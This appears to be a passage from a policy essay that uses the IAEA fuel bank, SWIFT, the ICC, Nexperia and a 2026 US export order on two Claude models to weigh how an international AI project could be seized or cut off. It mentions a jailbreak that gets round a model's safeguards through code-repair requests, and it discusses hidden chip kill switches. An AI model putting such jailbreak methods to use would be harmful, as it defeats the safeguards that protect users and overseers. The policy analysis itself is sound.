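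Kazakhstan, a former Soviet republic that gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited, hosts the fuel bank. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) contains the headquarters agreement, which Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed in August 2015. The IAEA owns the uranium. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate any of the agency's property, and Kazakh import and export bans do not apply to that property. Kazakh officials need the director general's consent to enter the store, except for safety inspections and emergencies, and the operator must record every such visit. The IAEA can put its own locks and seals on its property and install equipment to detect theft or forcible seizure, but the guards are Kazakh.

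Kazakhstan pays for the building, electricity and local staff, and charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage. Three arbitrators settle disputes between the two sides, and the president of the International Court of Justice fills any seat on the panel that the two sides leave empty. If Kazakhstan breaks the agreement and the bank has to leave, Kazakhstan pays for the move. The agreement took effect in January 2017 for ten years and renews itself for another ten unless one side gives a year's notice, so the deadline for giving notice to end it after the first term passed in January 2026.

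Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the obvious routes out run through Russia and China. The IAEA's board therefore approved a transit agreement with Russia alongside the headquarters agreement in 2015, and China signed its own in April 2017, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026). With two routes, neither neighbour can block the uranium by itself, but a customer on bad terms with both might still have trouble getting it.

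The IAEA fuel bank received its first low-enriched uranium (LEU) on 17 October 2019 (Dalton, 2019, *LEU Bank / First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational*). The bank, at the Ulba metal works in eastern Kazakhstan, holds 90 tonnes in 60 cylinders, enough to fill one large reactor once. The IAEA bought the uranium from the Kazakh company Kazatomprom and the French company Orano.

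American donors supplied more than 60% of the money for the IAEA fuel bank. According to Modern Power Systems, the United States pledged $49.5 million on top of NTI's $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan added $400,000. Neither the United States nor NTI owns any of the uranium or decides who gets it, and NTI called the bank the first international fuel bank that no single country would control. Russia had already set up its own reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which held 120 tonnes of uranium by December 2010. It offered the fuel to any IAEA member that complied with its inspection obligations, but that reserve is on a great power's territory.

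A country can draw on the Kazakh bank only if it has lost its normal fuel supply for non-commercial reasons and the IAEA is satisfied that it isn't diverting nuclear material. It must sign a supply agreement that allows only peaceful use and pay the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to restock the bank. The 2005 experts had expected customers to renounce enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but NTI notes that the bank does not require the protocol.

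The experts had also worried that a customer would have to persuade the 35 governments on the IAEA's board. The final rules let the director general decide by criteria fixed in advance, which removes much of the bargaining when a country needs fuel. But NTI points out that states the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the director general as objective. When Britain proposed a separate fuel guarantee, Iran's ambassador called its conditions discriminatory and said the guarantee would politicise the agency, according to Seed Daily. A government that says it enriches uranium because it cannot trust suppliers is therefore among the least likely to trust the bank or qualify for it.

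Nobody seems to have drawn on the fuel bank. Inspectors tested 24 of the cylinders in 2023 and the remaining 36 in 2024, and the newspaper *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* (2026) still described a stock of 90 tonnes in January 2026. This is no sign of failure, since a reserve can do its job without being used. But no one has tested whether the director general would release fuel to a country that a great power wanted to punish, or whether Russia or China would let it cross their territory.

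### A shared plant that includes Iran

In spring 2025, American and Iranian negotiators, with Oman mediating, discussed a regional consortium in which Iran would enrich uranium jointly with neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They did not agree on where to build the plant. Washington wanted it outside Iran, while Tehran would consider only a plant on its own soil.

In the mid-2000s Russia offered Iran a share in a joint enrichment venture on Russian territory if Iran stopped enriching uranium at home. Arms Control Today explained Iran's mixed response partly by its memory of Eurodif, where it had also bought a share.

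Both sides can use the 2005 study to support their case. If the plant stood in Iran, Iran could expel its partners and take the machines and the uranium. The IAEA experts calculated that uranium at the 3.5% level used in power stations has already had six tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and uranium at 20% has had nine tenths. If the plant stood in another country, Iran would again own a share of a plant whose product the host could withhold. Hiding the technology from Iran, as Urenco does with some customers, would achieve little because Iran already builds its own centrifuges.

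Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before negotiators had reached an agreement. By the spring of 2026 negotiators were talking again, and according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal*, they had to decide what to do with the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated the stock at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, most of the way to bomb grade.

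Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to take Iran's highly enriched uranium after meeting the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, on 26 May, according to a *Financial Times* report that *Al Bayan* summarised. The fuel bank has no licence for uranium so highly enriched, so taking it would require a new store and a new legal agreement. Two days earlier, senior Iranian sources had said that Tehran had not agreed to hand over the stock and that nuclear matters lay outside the first stage of the talks. A consortium was then still only a proposal, and the dispute over its site was unresolved.

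Delivering fuel years in advance might make the plant's location matter less. If Iran held enough finished fuel at home to run its reactors through a long dispute, a foreign host that cut off supply could hurt it only slowly. The 2005 experts pointed out that finished fuel is made to fit a particular reactor, so a shared bank can't easily stock it, but a single customer could. The United States would then have to accept a large stock of enriched uranium in Iran, though in a form that takes extra steps to turn into bomb material.

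### Fuel, servers and copies of the weights

Ho and colleagues compared their Frontier AI Collaborative to the fuel bank, and the comparison holds for a country that fears losing access to other people's models. But if a fuel seller later refuses to trade, the reactor still runs until the fuel already delivered is spent, which gives its owner time to find another supplier. A member that uses a model through the project's servers is more like a country that imports electricity by cable, because the host can cut it off immediately, as happened to users of two AI models in June 2026.

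A copy of the weights would be more like delivered fuel, and safer for the member than uranium because running a model doesn't use it up. The member would still need chips, which wear out, so a hostile government could put pressure on it over several years by withholding replacements.

Members of an international AI project would find it harder to accept another member holding a copy of the model's weights than a stock of reactor fuel. Ninety tonnes of reactor-grade uranium is a fixed amount, and a country that wanted bombs from it would still need centrifuges to enrich it further. A member with a copy of the weights would face neither limit. The fuel bank involved a milder version of this risk because it stored uranium as hexafluoride, the form most useful to customers and, according to IAEA experts, the easiest to enrich to bomb grade. Its designers could accept the risk because the stock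 was small and inspectors could count the cylinders.

A project could keep a similar reserve. It might place an encrypted copy of its model in a data centre it owned in a third country, with enough chips to serve members the main host had cut off. An official would restore their access under conditions the members had written beforehand, and the weights would stay in the data centre. But unlike hexafluoride, which keeps for decades, an AI model can fall behind within months. The main host would have to keep sending new versions, and could let the reserve become outdated without breaking an agreement not to interfere with it.

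The reserve's host would also be more tempted to seize it than Kazakhstan is to seize the fuel bank. The Ulba works once held more than ten times as much nuclear material of its own as the bank does, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant that could turn the bank's uranium into anything more dangerous. Sole control of one reactor load is worth little to Kazakhstan, so by the inequality for seizure, even modest penalties are enough to deter it. A leading AI model could be worth far more to a host with the chips to run it.

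There is also not yet much of a market to back up such a reserve. The IAEA experts counted enrichment capacity of about 50 million units a year in the mid-2000s against demand of about 38 million, and gave the example of a Finnish power station that had bought enrichment from three companies within two years. Most customers could switch suppliers, so the bank needed to cover only the rare country that could not. Far fewer companies offer the most advanced AI models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so a country out of favour with both governments would need the reserve for all of its supply.

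## SWIFT and the International Criminal Court: small host states and American reach

Kazakhstan is a safe home for the fuel bank partly because it could do little with the uranium. An international AI project might likewise choose a small host state that no rival fears. Two organisations hosted by small states, SWIFT and the International Criminal Court (ICC), are test cases for this idea. SWIFT, a cooperative of banks that carries payment instructions between them, has its headquarters near Brussels. The ICC, which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, sits in The Hague. Neither Belgium nor the Netherlands has tried to take over the organisation it hosts. The United States hosts neither organisation and never joined the court, yet it has put heavy pressure on both.

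### How American subpoenas reached a Belgian cooperative

A bank that wants a foreign bank to pay someone sends it a SWIFT message naming the payer, the payee and the amount. In the early 2000s SWIFT stored every message for 124 days in two data centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, so that no messages would be lost if one failed. The American centre therefore held copies of messages about payments between a French bank and a German one.

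After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury set up a programme to trace terrorists' money and subpoenaed records from SWIFT's American branch. SWIFT complied after negotiating some limits on the Treasury's access. The press revealed the programme in June 2006.

Belgium's intelligence and security committee asked the Belgian Privacy Commission, the country's privacy regulator, for its view, according to the Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006). EDRi's *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws* (2006) reports that the Commission found SWIFT was caught between American and European law, but had made errors of judgement and broken Belgian privacy rules. SWIFT (2006) replied that the subpoenas were lawful and mandatory, and that the Commission was wrong to treat it as a data controller, the party responsible under privacy law for how data are used.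 Both sides had a point, since an organisation with machines in two jurisdictions can break the rules of one by obeying the other.

SWIFT responded by building a third centre in Switzerland, at a cost of 150 million euros according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International E-news, Issue 61*. It also split its traffic into a European and a Trans-Atlantic zone, and since early 2010 it has processed and stored messages between European countries only in Europe. The Swiss centre also backs up the American one, according to SWIFT's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones*, so the redesign served reliability as well as privacy.

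Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009) reports that Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorist judge who had reviewed the American programme for the European Commission, warned that the move might seriously compromise it. A subpoena to SWIFT's American branch would no longer reach the European data, so Washington had to ask the EU. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but accepted a second, with stronger safeguards, that July. SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that the cooperative must now answer binding requests for data held in its EU centre, although the agreement does not cover ordinary euro transfers within Europe.

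Before 2010 the Americans could order a company to hand over the data. After the machines moved, they could still get it, but they needed a treaty that a foreign parliament could refuse. This was a gain for the EU, which had negotiated over the privacy of its own citizens. Iran and China also had banks on the network but took no part in the talks.

### Who ordered the disconnections

SWIFT says it is neutral and leaves decisions on sanctions to governments. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a bill to penalise it if it went on serving Iranian banks under sanctions. The next month the EU, which had its own nuclear dispute with Iran, forbade messaging companies to serve the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT cut off about 30 of them and reconnected most in 2016, after the nuclear deal between Iran and the great powers took effect.

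In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions. The EU stayed in the deal and extended its Blocking Statute, a law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, to cover the American measures. Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary, warned that SWIFT could itself face sanctions if it kept serving Iranian banks on the US sanctions list. That November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, although it was bound by EU law, and called the step regrettable but necessary for the stability of the financial system. SWIFT's directors come from large banks, which could hardly do international business without access to dollars.

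The Russian case of 2022 is simpler, because the EU gave the order itself. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission, the United States, Britain, Canada and three large EU states announced that they would remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. SWIFT disconnected seven banks on 12 March under an EU regulation. The EU at first left out Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European companies paid for Russian energy through them. It added Sberbank and two others in June.

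Moscow thus had good reason to see SWIFT as a Western institution. SWIFT is based in Belgium, which is small but belongs to the EU and NATO, and it must obey EU law. If SWIFT had been based in a country outside both, it would have avoided the EU's 2022 order, but probably not the American threat of 2018.

### The Russian and Chinese alternatives

Russia began building its own messaging system, SPFS, after the sanctions of 2014. It had 573 participants in mid-2026, down from 584 in 2024, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). Traffic fell 11% in 2025, which the Russian central bank attributes to several large banks temporarily switching to another of its systems. Outside pressure also keeps SPFS small. In June 2024 the EU banned EU banks abroad from using SPFS, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it might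 sanction them for joining.

China's CIPS, which settles payments in yuan, is much larger. When it opened in 2015, it had 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. By the end of August 2026, it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to Xinhua's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026). Nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* (2026).

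CIPS does not free most of its users from SWIFT, though. Natixis, a French bank (2026), points out that indirect participants still need SWIFT messages to reach the direct ones, and 89% of participants are indirect. Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, argues in the Báo Mới report that the yearly totals matter less than having a working system that payments can easily switch to. On this view, CIPS matters most because it lets banks threaten to leave SWIFT. That threat is more credible from a bank with a direct connection than from one that still needs SWIFT to use CIPS.

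### Sanctions on the court's people

The ICC claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not members. The US objects to the court investigating American soldiers in Afghanistan and to its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials, and the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was sanctioned first. By August 2026 the sanctions covered 13 current and former officials, including nine of the 18 judges, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026).

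The sanctions reached these officials in The Hague through private companies. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told AP that she lost her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Her cards came from banks in the Netherlands and Canada, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026), and neither country had sanctioned her. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou cannot use any Visa or Mastercard.

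The Netherlands has a headquarters agreement with the ICC, but it cannot order a bank to risk an American fine. The EU could extend its Blocking Statute to the U.S. sanctions on the court. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) doubts that this would help, because a European fine for obeying the sanctions would rarely outweigh what a bank could lose in the United States by defying them. SWIFT faced the same choice between European and American penalties in 2018.

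### The prosecutor's email

In 2025 Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account, and press reports attributed this to the company enforcing the sanctions. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC", as quoted in TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*. This statement covers the court as a whole and leaves open whether Microsoft, or the court at Microsoft's request, disconnected Khan alone.

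In late 2025 the International Criminal Court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* reports that the court was using openDesk by the autumn of 2026. Geert-Jan Knoops, a defence lawyer at the court, told the Russian news agency TASS that it was Microsoft that ended the relationship, and Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* repeats his account. ANP's version is better supported because it relies on a *Financial Times* interview with the court's deputy prosecutor and fits the court's 2025 plan.

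On either account, a court with about 900 employees replaced its office software in roughly a year. Its main work is reading evidence and holding hearings, which require word processors and email that other suppliers can provide.

### Sanctions on the court itself

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the whole court on its sanctions list. This freezes any court property in American hands and forbids Americans to give the court money, goods or services without a licence. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes the licences the US Treasury issued the same day. One allows salaries, rent, insurance and members' contributions until 7 April 2027. Another allows email, cloud storage, cybersecurity and business software with no end date, though not for officials who are themselves on the list. The State Department has said it may adjust the first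 licence depending on "meaningful progress" by the court's members.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the aim was to shield Americans from prosecution. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) argues that the licence amounts to an ultimatum, and that meeting the American demands would let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute. Members have discussed ending the court's power to try sitting heads of state. But two thirds of them would have to approve that change to the court's treaty, and it would then need ratification. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) cites an estimate that a vote could not come before December 2027, eight months after the licence runs out.

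Banking is the court's most pressing problem. Diplomats have discussed having the European Central Bank hold the court's funds, and they hope for a solution by mid-February. The court has paid some salaries in advance, and Japan, its largest contributor, paid its 2026 share early. The member states' annual assembly was due to meet in New York but moved to The Hague because sanctioned officials and some delegates could not travel to the United States.

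So far the sanctions have damaged the court without stopping it. Its largest trial, of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, opened on 30 November. But the licences still cover most of its daily business, so the full sanctions have yet to take effect.

### What the same pressure would do to an AI project

Some proposals for AI facilities would make the data centre inviolable, but a headquarters agreement to that effect would bind only the host state. If a project built its data centre in Switzerland but bought American chips, rented extra capacity from an American cloud company and paid its bills in dollars, the United States could put pressure on it in several ways without sending anyone to Switzerland.

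SWIFT's Swiss centre kept European messages out of reach of an American subpoena because SWIFT ran the centre itself and the EU was willing to back it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Renting Swiss servers from such a company would therefore protect the model weights much less than owning the servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews, so a project that rented would probably rent from one of them.

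The United States could also put the project on its sanctions list. The project's American engineers would then need a licence to keep working, and European banks might close its accounts, as they cancelled Prost's cards. If Washington also refused export permits for new chips, the project would fall behind competitors that could still buy them.

An AI project that lost access to American chips could not escape as the court did, because it would have to find equally good chips and rewrite much of its code for them. The most advanced alternatives to American designs come from Chinese companies, and using their products would raise the same fear in Washington.

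### China's questions to Nvidia

A power that sells the project its chips may also be able to control them. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and AI experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It asked the company to explain the risks and submit documents.

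Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door or kill switch. The regulator published no evidence of either, and Beijing had a commercial motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion had some basis, because a bill then before the US Congress would have required exported AI chips to carry a means of verifying their location.

Nvidia could not settle the matter with an assurance, because it would have said the same thing if the back door existed. Japan could not convince Russia of its strength in 1904 for the same reason. Inspectors can check that a data centre is in Switzerland far more easily than they can show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. If an international AI project ran entirely on American chips, Beijing would ask the same questions about it, and the project's own staff might not know the answers.

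### Depending on several powers at once

Since no project could make all its own machines, it might do better to depend on several great powers than on none. If it needed American chips, Chinese components and European manufacturing equipment, no power could run it alone for long, so seizing it would be worth less. A power that stopped supplying it would also hurt its own suppliers and might face retaliation.

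There is some evidence that this kind of restraint works. The EU spared Sberbank for three months while Europe still needed Russian energy. The licence that lets American companies keep selling software and cloud services to the ICC has no end date. In Cybernews, Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University, interprets this as an attempt to avoid giving Europe more reason to abandon American suppliers.

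But needing several suppliers at once also gives each of them a way to stop the project. Suppose each of three powers has an independent 5% chance of cutting the project off each year. If the project needs all three, the chance that at least one cuts it off in a given year is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5% for a single supplier. Mutual restraint would have to lower each power's chance to about 1.7% to make the project as safe as it would be with one supplier. If any one of the three could supply everything the project needs, it would stop only if all three cut it off in the same year, a chance of about one in 8,000. Without strong mutual restraint, then, depending on several powers makes the project harder to stop only if they can replace one another.

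The powers may also act together. In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a joint declaration in which, according to Human Rights Watch, they voiced concern for the immunity of state officials and warned the ICC and similar bodies not to "abuse their jurisdiction". Russia has its own grievance, the court's arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. Diplomats told reporters that both Washington and Moscow were pressing countries to leave the court. The three rivals joined in opposing an institution that threatened them all, and they might do the same to an AI project that refused to serve any of them.

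A project could run on both American and Chinese chips, with each set able to carry the essential work alone. This would cost more, and engineers would have to maintain software for both, but neither government could halt the project by withholding parts or using a hidden switch. Staff could also run the same calculations on both sets and compare the results, which should agree apart from small rounding differences. A larger difference would show that something was wrong with one of the sets, though the comparison would not reveal a chip secretly copying the weights.

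## Two orders by host governments: Nexperia in 2025 and two Claude models in 2026

The Netherlands has never tried to take over the International Criminal Court, but in September 2025 it used a 1952 emergency law against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models. Both governments acted through written orders under existing laws, without using force.

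### The Dutch emergency law

Nexperia makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. It grew out of the chip division of the Dutch electronics company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Other governments were uneasy about the Chinese ownership. Britain forced Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Wales, and Germany excluded it from subsidies. In late 2023, Nexperia opened talks with the Dutch economics ministry about how to ease such concerns.

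Vincent Karremans, the minister who issued the order, gives the official timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025). In his account, the ministry first heard on 18 September that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled. Zhang had founded Wingtech, which supported him. The ministry also heard of advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and laboratories once enough had been transferred. Karremans issued the order on 30 September.

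He used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. It lets a minister give orders to the owner of goods if he thinks this is necessary to keep the goods available in preparation for an emergency. When members of parliament asked which emergency he had in mind, Karremans argued that a serious threat to the country's economic security can count as one, and that the emergency need only be conceivable (reply printed with the questions of Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He said he had examined other measures and found none suitable, but he refused to publish the legal advice.

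The order forbade any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, while normal production continued. Karremans told parliament that the state had become a supervisor and that reports of the Netherlands taking control were wrong. He was right that he could not run the factories, but Wingtech could no longer sell, move or reorganise anything important in its own company without his consent.

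The Dutch government told Britain and Germany, where Nexperia has large factories, on the day of the order, and the United States and China almost immediately afterwards. The Dutch public learned of it on 12 October, only because others had revealed it. Karremans had told few people because he feared that Zhang's transfers would speed up if the order became known.

### How the court took Wingtech's votes

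On 1 October several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which deals with disputes about company management. The chamber suspended Zhang almost at once. After a hearing it appointed an outside director with a decisive vote and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator, so Wingtech lost its votes through the court's order rather than the minister's.

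The two proceedings were legally separate, and the Dutch government calls them completely separate. But the state joined the court case as an interested party, and Karremans (2025) acknowledged in another letter that the measures the directors wanted would further reduce the risk the order was meant to prevent. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia within about a week and had little reason to see the two proceedings as unrelated.

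The court's later findings support part of the minister's case. In February 2026 it ordered an investigation of Nexperia and upheld Zhang's suspension, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The judges found that the company had handled a conflict of interest without due care. They also saw signs that Zhang, "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", had changed its strategy without consulting colleagues. Wingtech's lawyers portrayed Zhang as a businessman steering the company through political trouble.

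The threat was probably an American regulation, the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies owned by firms on a US blacklist. The Dutch were seeking an exemption for Nexperia. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that he had acted without instructions from any other country. Nothing in the published documents contradicts him. But a Chinese government already suspicious of the United States could easily conclude that a small host state had used its own law to carry out American policy.

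### China's response

Nexperia makes its silicon wafers mostly in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips and package and test the chips. On 4 October, four days after the Dutch order, China required an export licence for everything leaving Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers did not know how to get licences and waited a long time for them. Some carmakers ran short of chips. Honda halted production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was among those looking for other suppliers.

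Beijing also claimed that the Dutch had invoked the Act unlawfully. Karremans reported broad support from European governments, though they worried about the shortages. Exports resumed after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, and on 1 November the United States announced the arrangement as part of a wider trade deal. The United States and China thus settled the most urgent part of a dispute that had begun between China and the Netherlands.

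Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called this a constructive step after a Chinese "show of goodwill". In a letter to the Tweede Kamer that day, he also gave as reasons that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had alarmed him and that the court's measures were still in force. The company still had to report any movement of production equipment or knowledge between its sites. The order could last only a year, so even while suspended it should have lapsed by October 2026.

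In a later debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, a member of the small pro-European party Volt accepted that Karremans had needed to act but called the execution messy. Karremans had told *The Guardian* that he would do it all again, and less than a week later he suspended the order. He argues that without it Europe would have lost its last capacity to make such chips and become wholly dependent on other countries. This is plausible, but it rests largely on evidence he has kept confidential.

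### A company in two halves

The suspension did not return Nexperia to its owner, because the court's measures stayed in place. The Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, and the Chinese unit stopped following the head office's instructions. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

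In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, China, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. The Amsterdam court responded in November by ordering Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in China and not to enforce a Chinese preservation order, with penalties of up to 300 million euros.

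Wingtech rejects the ruling and will appeal. It says that the Dutch order has no effect in China and that anyone who helps breach the Chinese measures may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A manager with duties in both countries could now break one court's order by obeying the other's.

### The order to Anthropic

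Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, mainly against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to selected partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic said that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this included its own foreign employees.

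American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so an engineer in San Francisco with a British or Indian passport was in the same position as a customer in London or Mumbai. Gold reports in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (CNN) that officials had earlier suggested using an executive order to ban foreign nationals from working on such models, but that the ban never reached a draft.

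Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had shut off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace every internal tool that might call the two models automatically, since a foreign employee could be using them without knowing it.

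### The legal basis and the evidence

The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security. This one cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about exports that might help foreign military intelligence, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that this was the first American export control aimed at particular AI models.

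The law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model in the United States answers a question from someone abroad, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that the government's authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick for his legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

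According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials supplied only verbal evidence. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

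Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department that the models could be jailbroken, according to press reports summarised in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, denied that the order was based on a phone call and told Congress that it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that such a letter does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

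The two sides already distrusted each other. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and a judge had put the label on hold. This dispute gave people a reason to suspect that the June order was a punishment, though it does not show that it was.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a good argument against trying to control a file that has already spread, but it fits this case less well. Customers reached the models through Anthropic's servers, which the company could switch off and did the same evening. The government could stop all use of the models within hours, but it could not block only foreign users.

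### How access returned

Anthropic's managers went to Washington to negotiate. In late June the Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

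Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had acted after it agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that he publicly described two weeks of joint work to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required Anthropic to get approval before releasing a model. The controls thus gave the government a power of approval that Congress had not explicitly granted, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to accept it.

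Foreign users had no part in these negotiations. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the order made no exception for British citizens. For a government that relies on a project's models, who regains access first matters as much as the cut-off. In June the first organisations to regain the stronger model were all American.

### Why a legal order is more tempting than a raid

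Neither government seized the company's property or ran its machines, the actions a rival fears most. The Dutch government froze the power of Nexperia's owner to make changes, and the US government decided who could use the two Claude models. But either power would be enough to ruin another state's stake in an international AI project. A host that can forbid transfers can stop members from moving the project elsewhere, and a host that can decide who uses the models controls the outputs without taking the weights.

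A government needs fewer people of its own for a legal order than for a raid, which takes armed officers and technicians who can run what they capture. An official signs the order, and the company's own staff carry it out to avoid prosecution or fines. Both governments told few people in advance and gave the companies no useful notice. Both also had broad legal grounds, since the Dutch minister needed only a conceivable emergency and the Americans needed only a risk that they assessed themselves.

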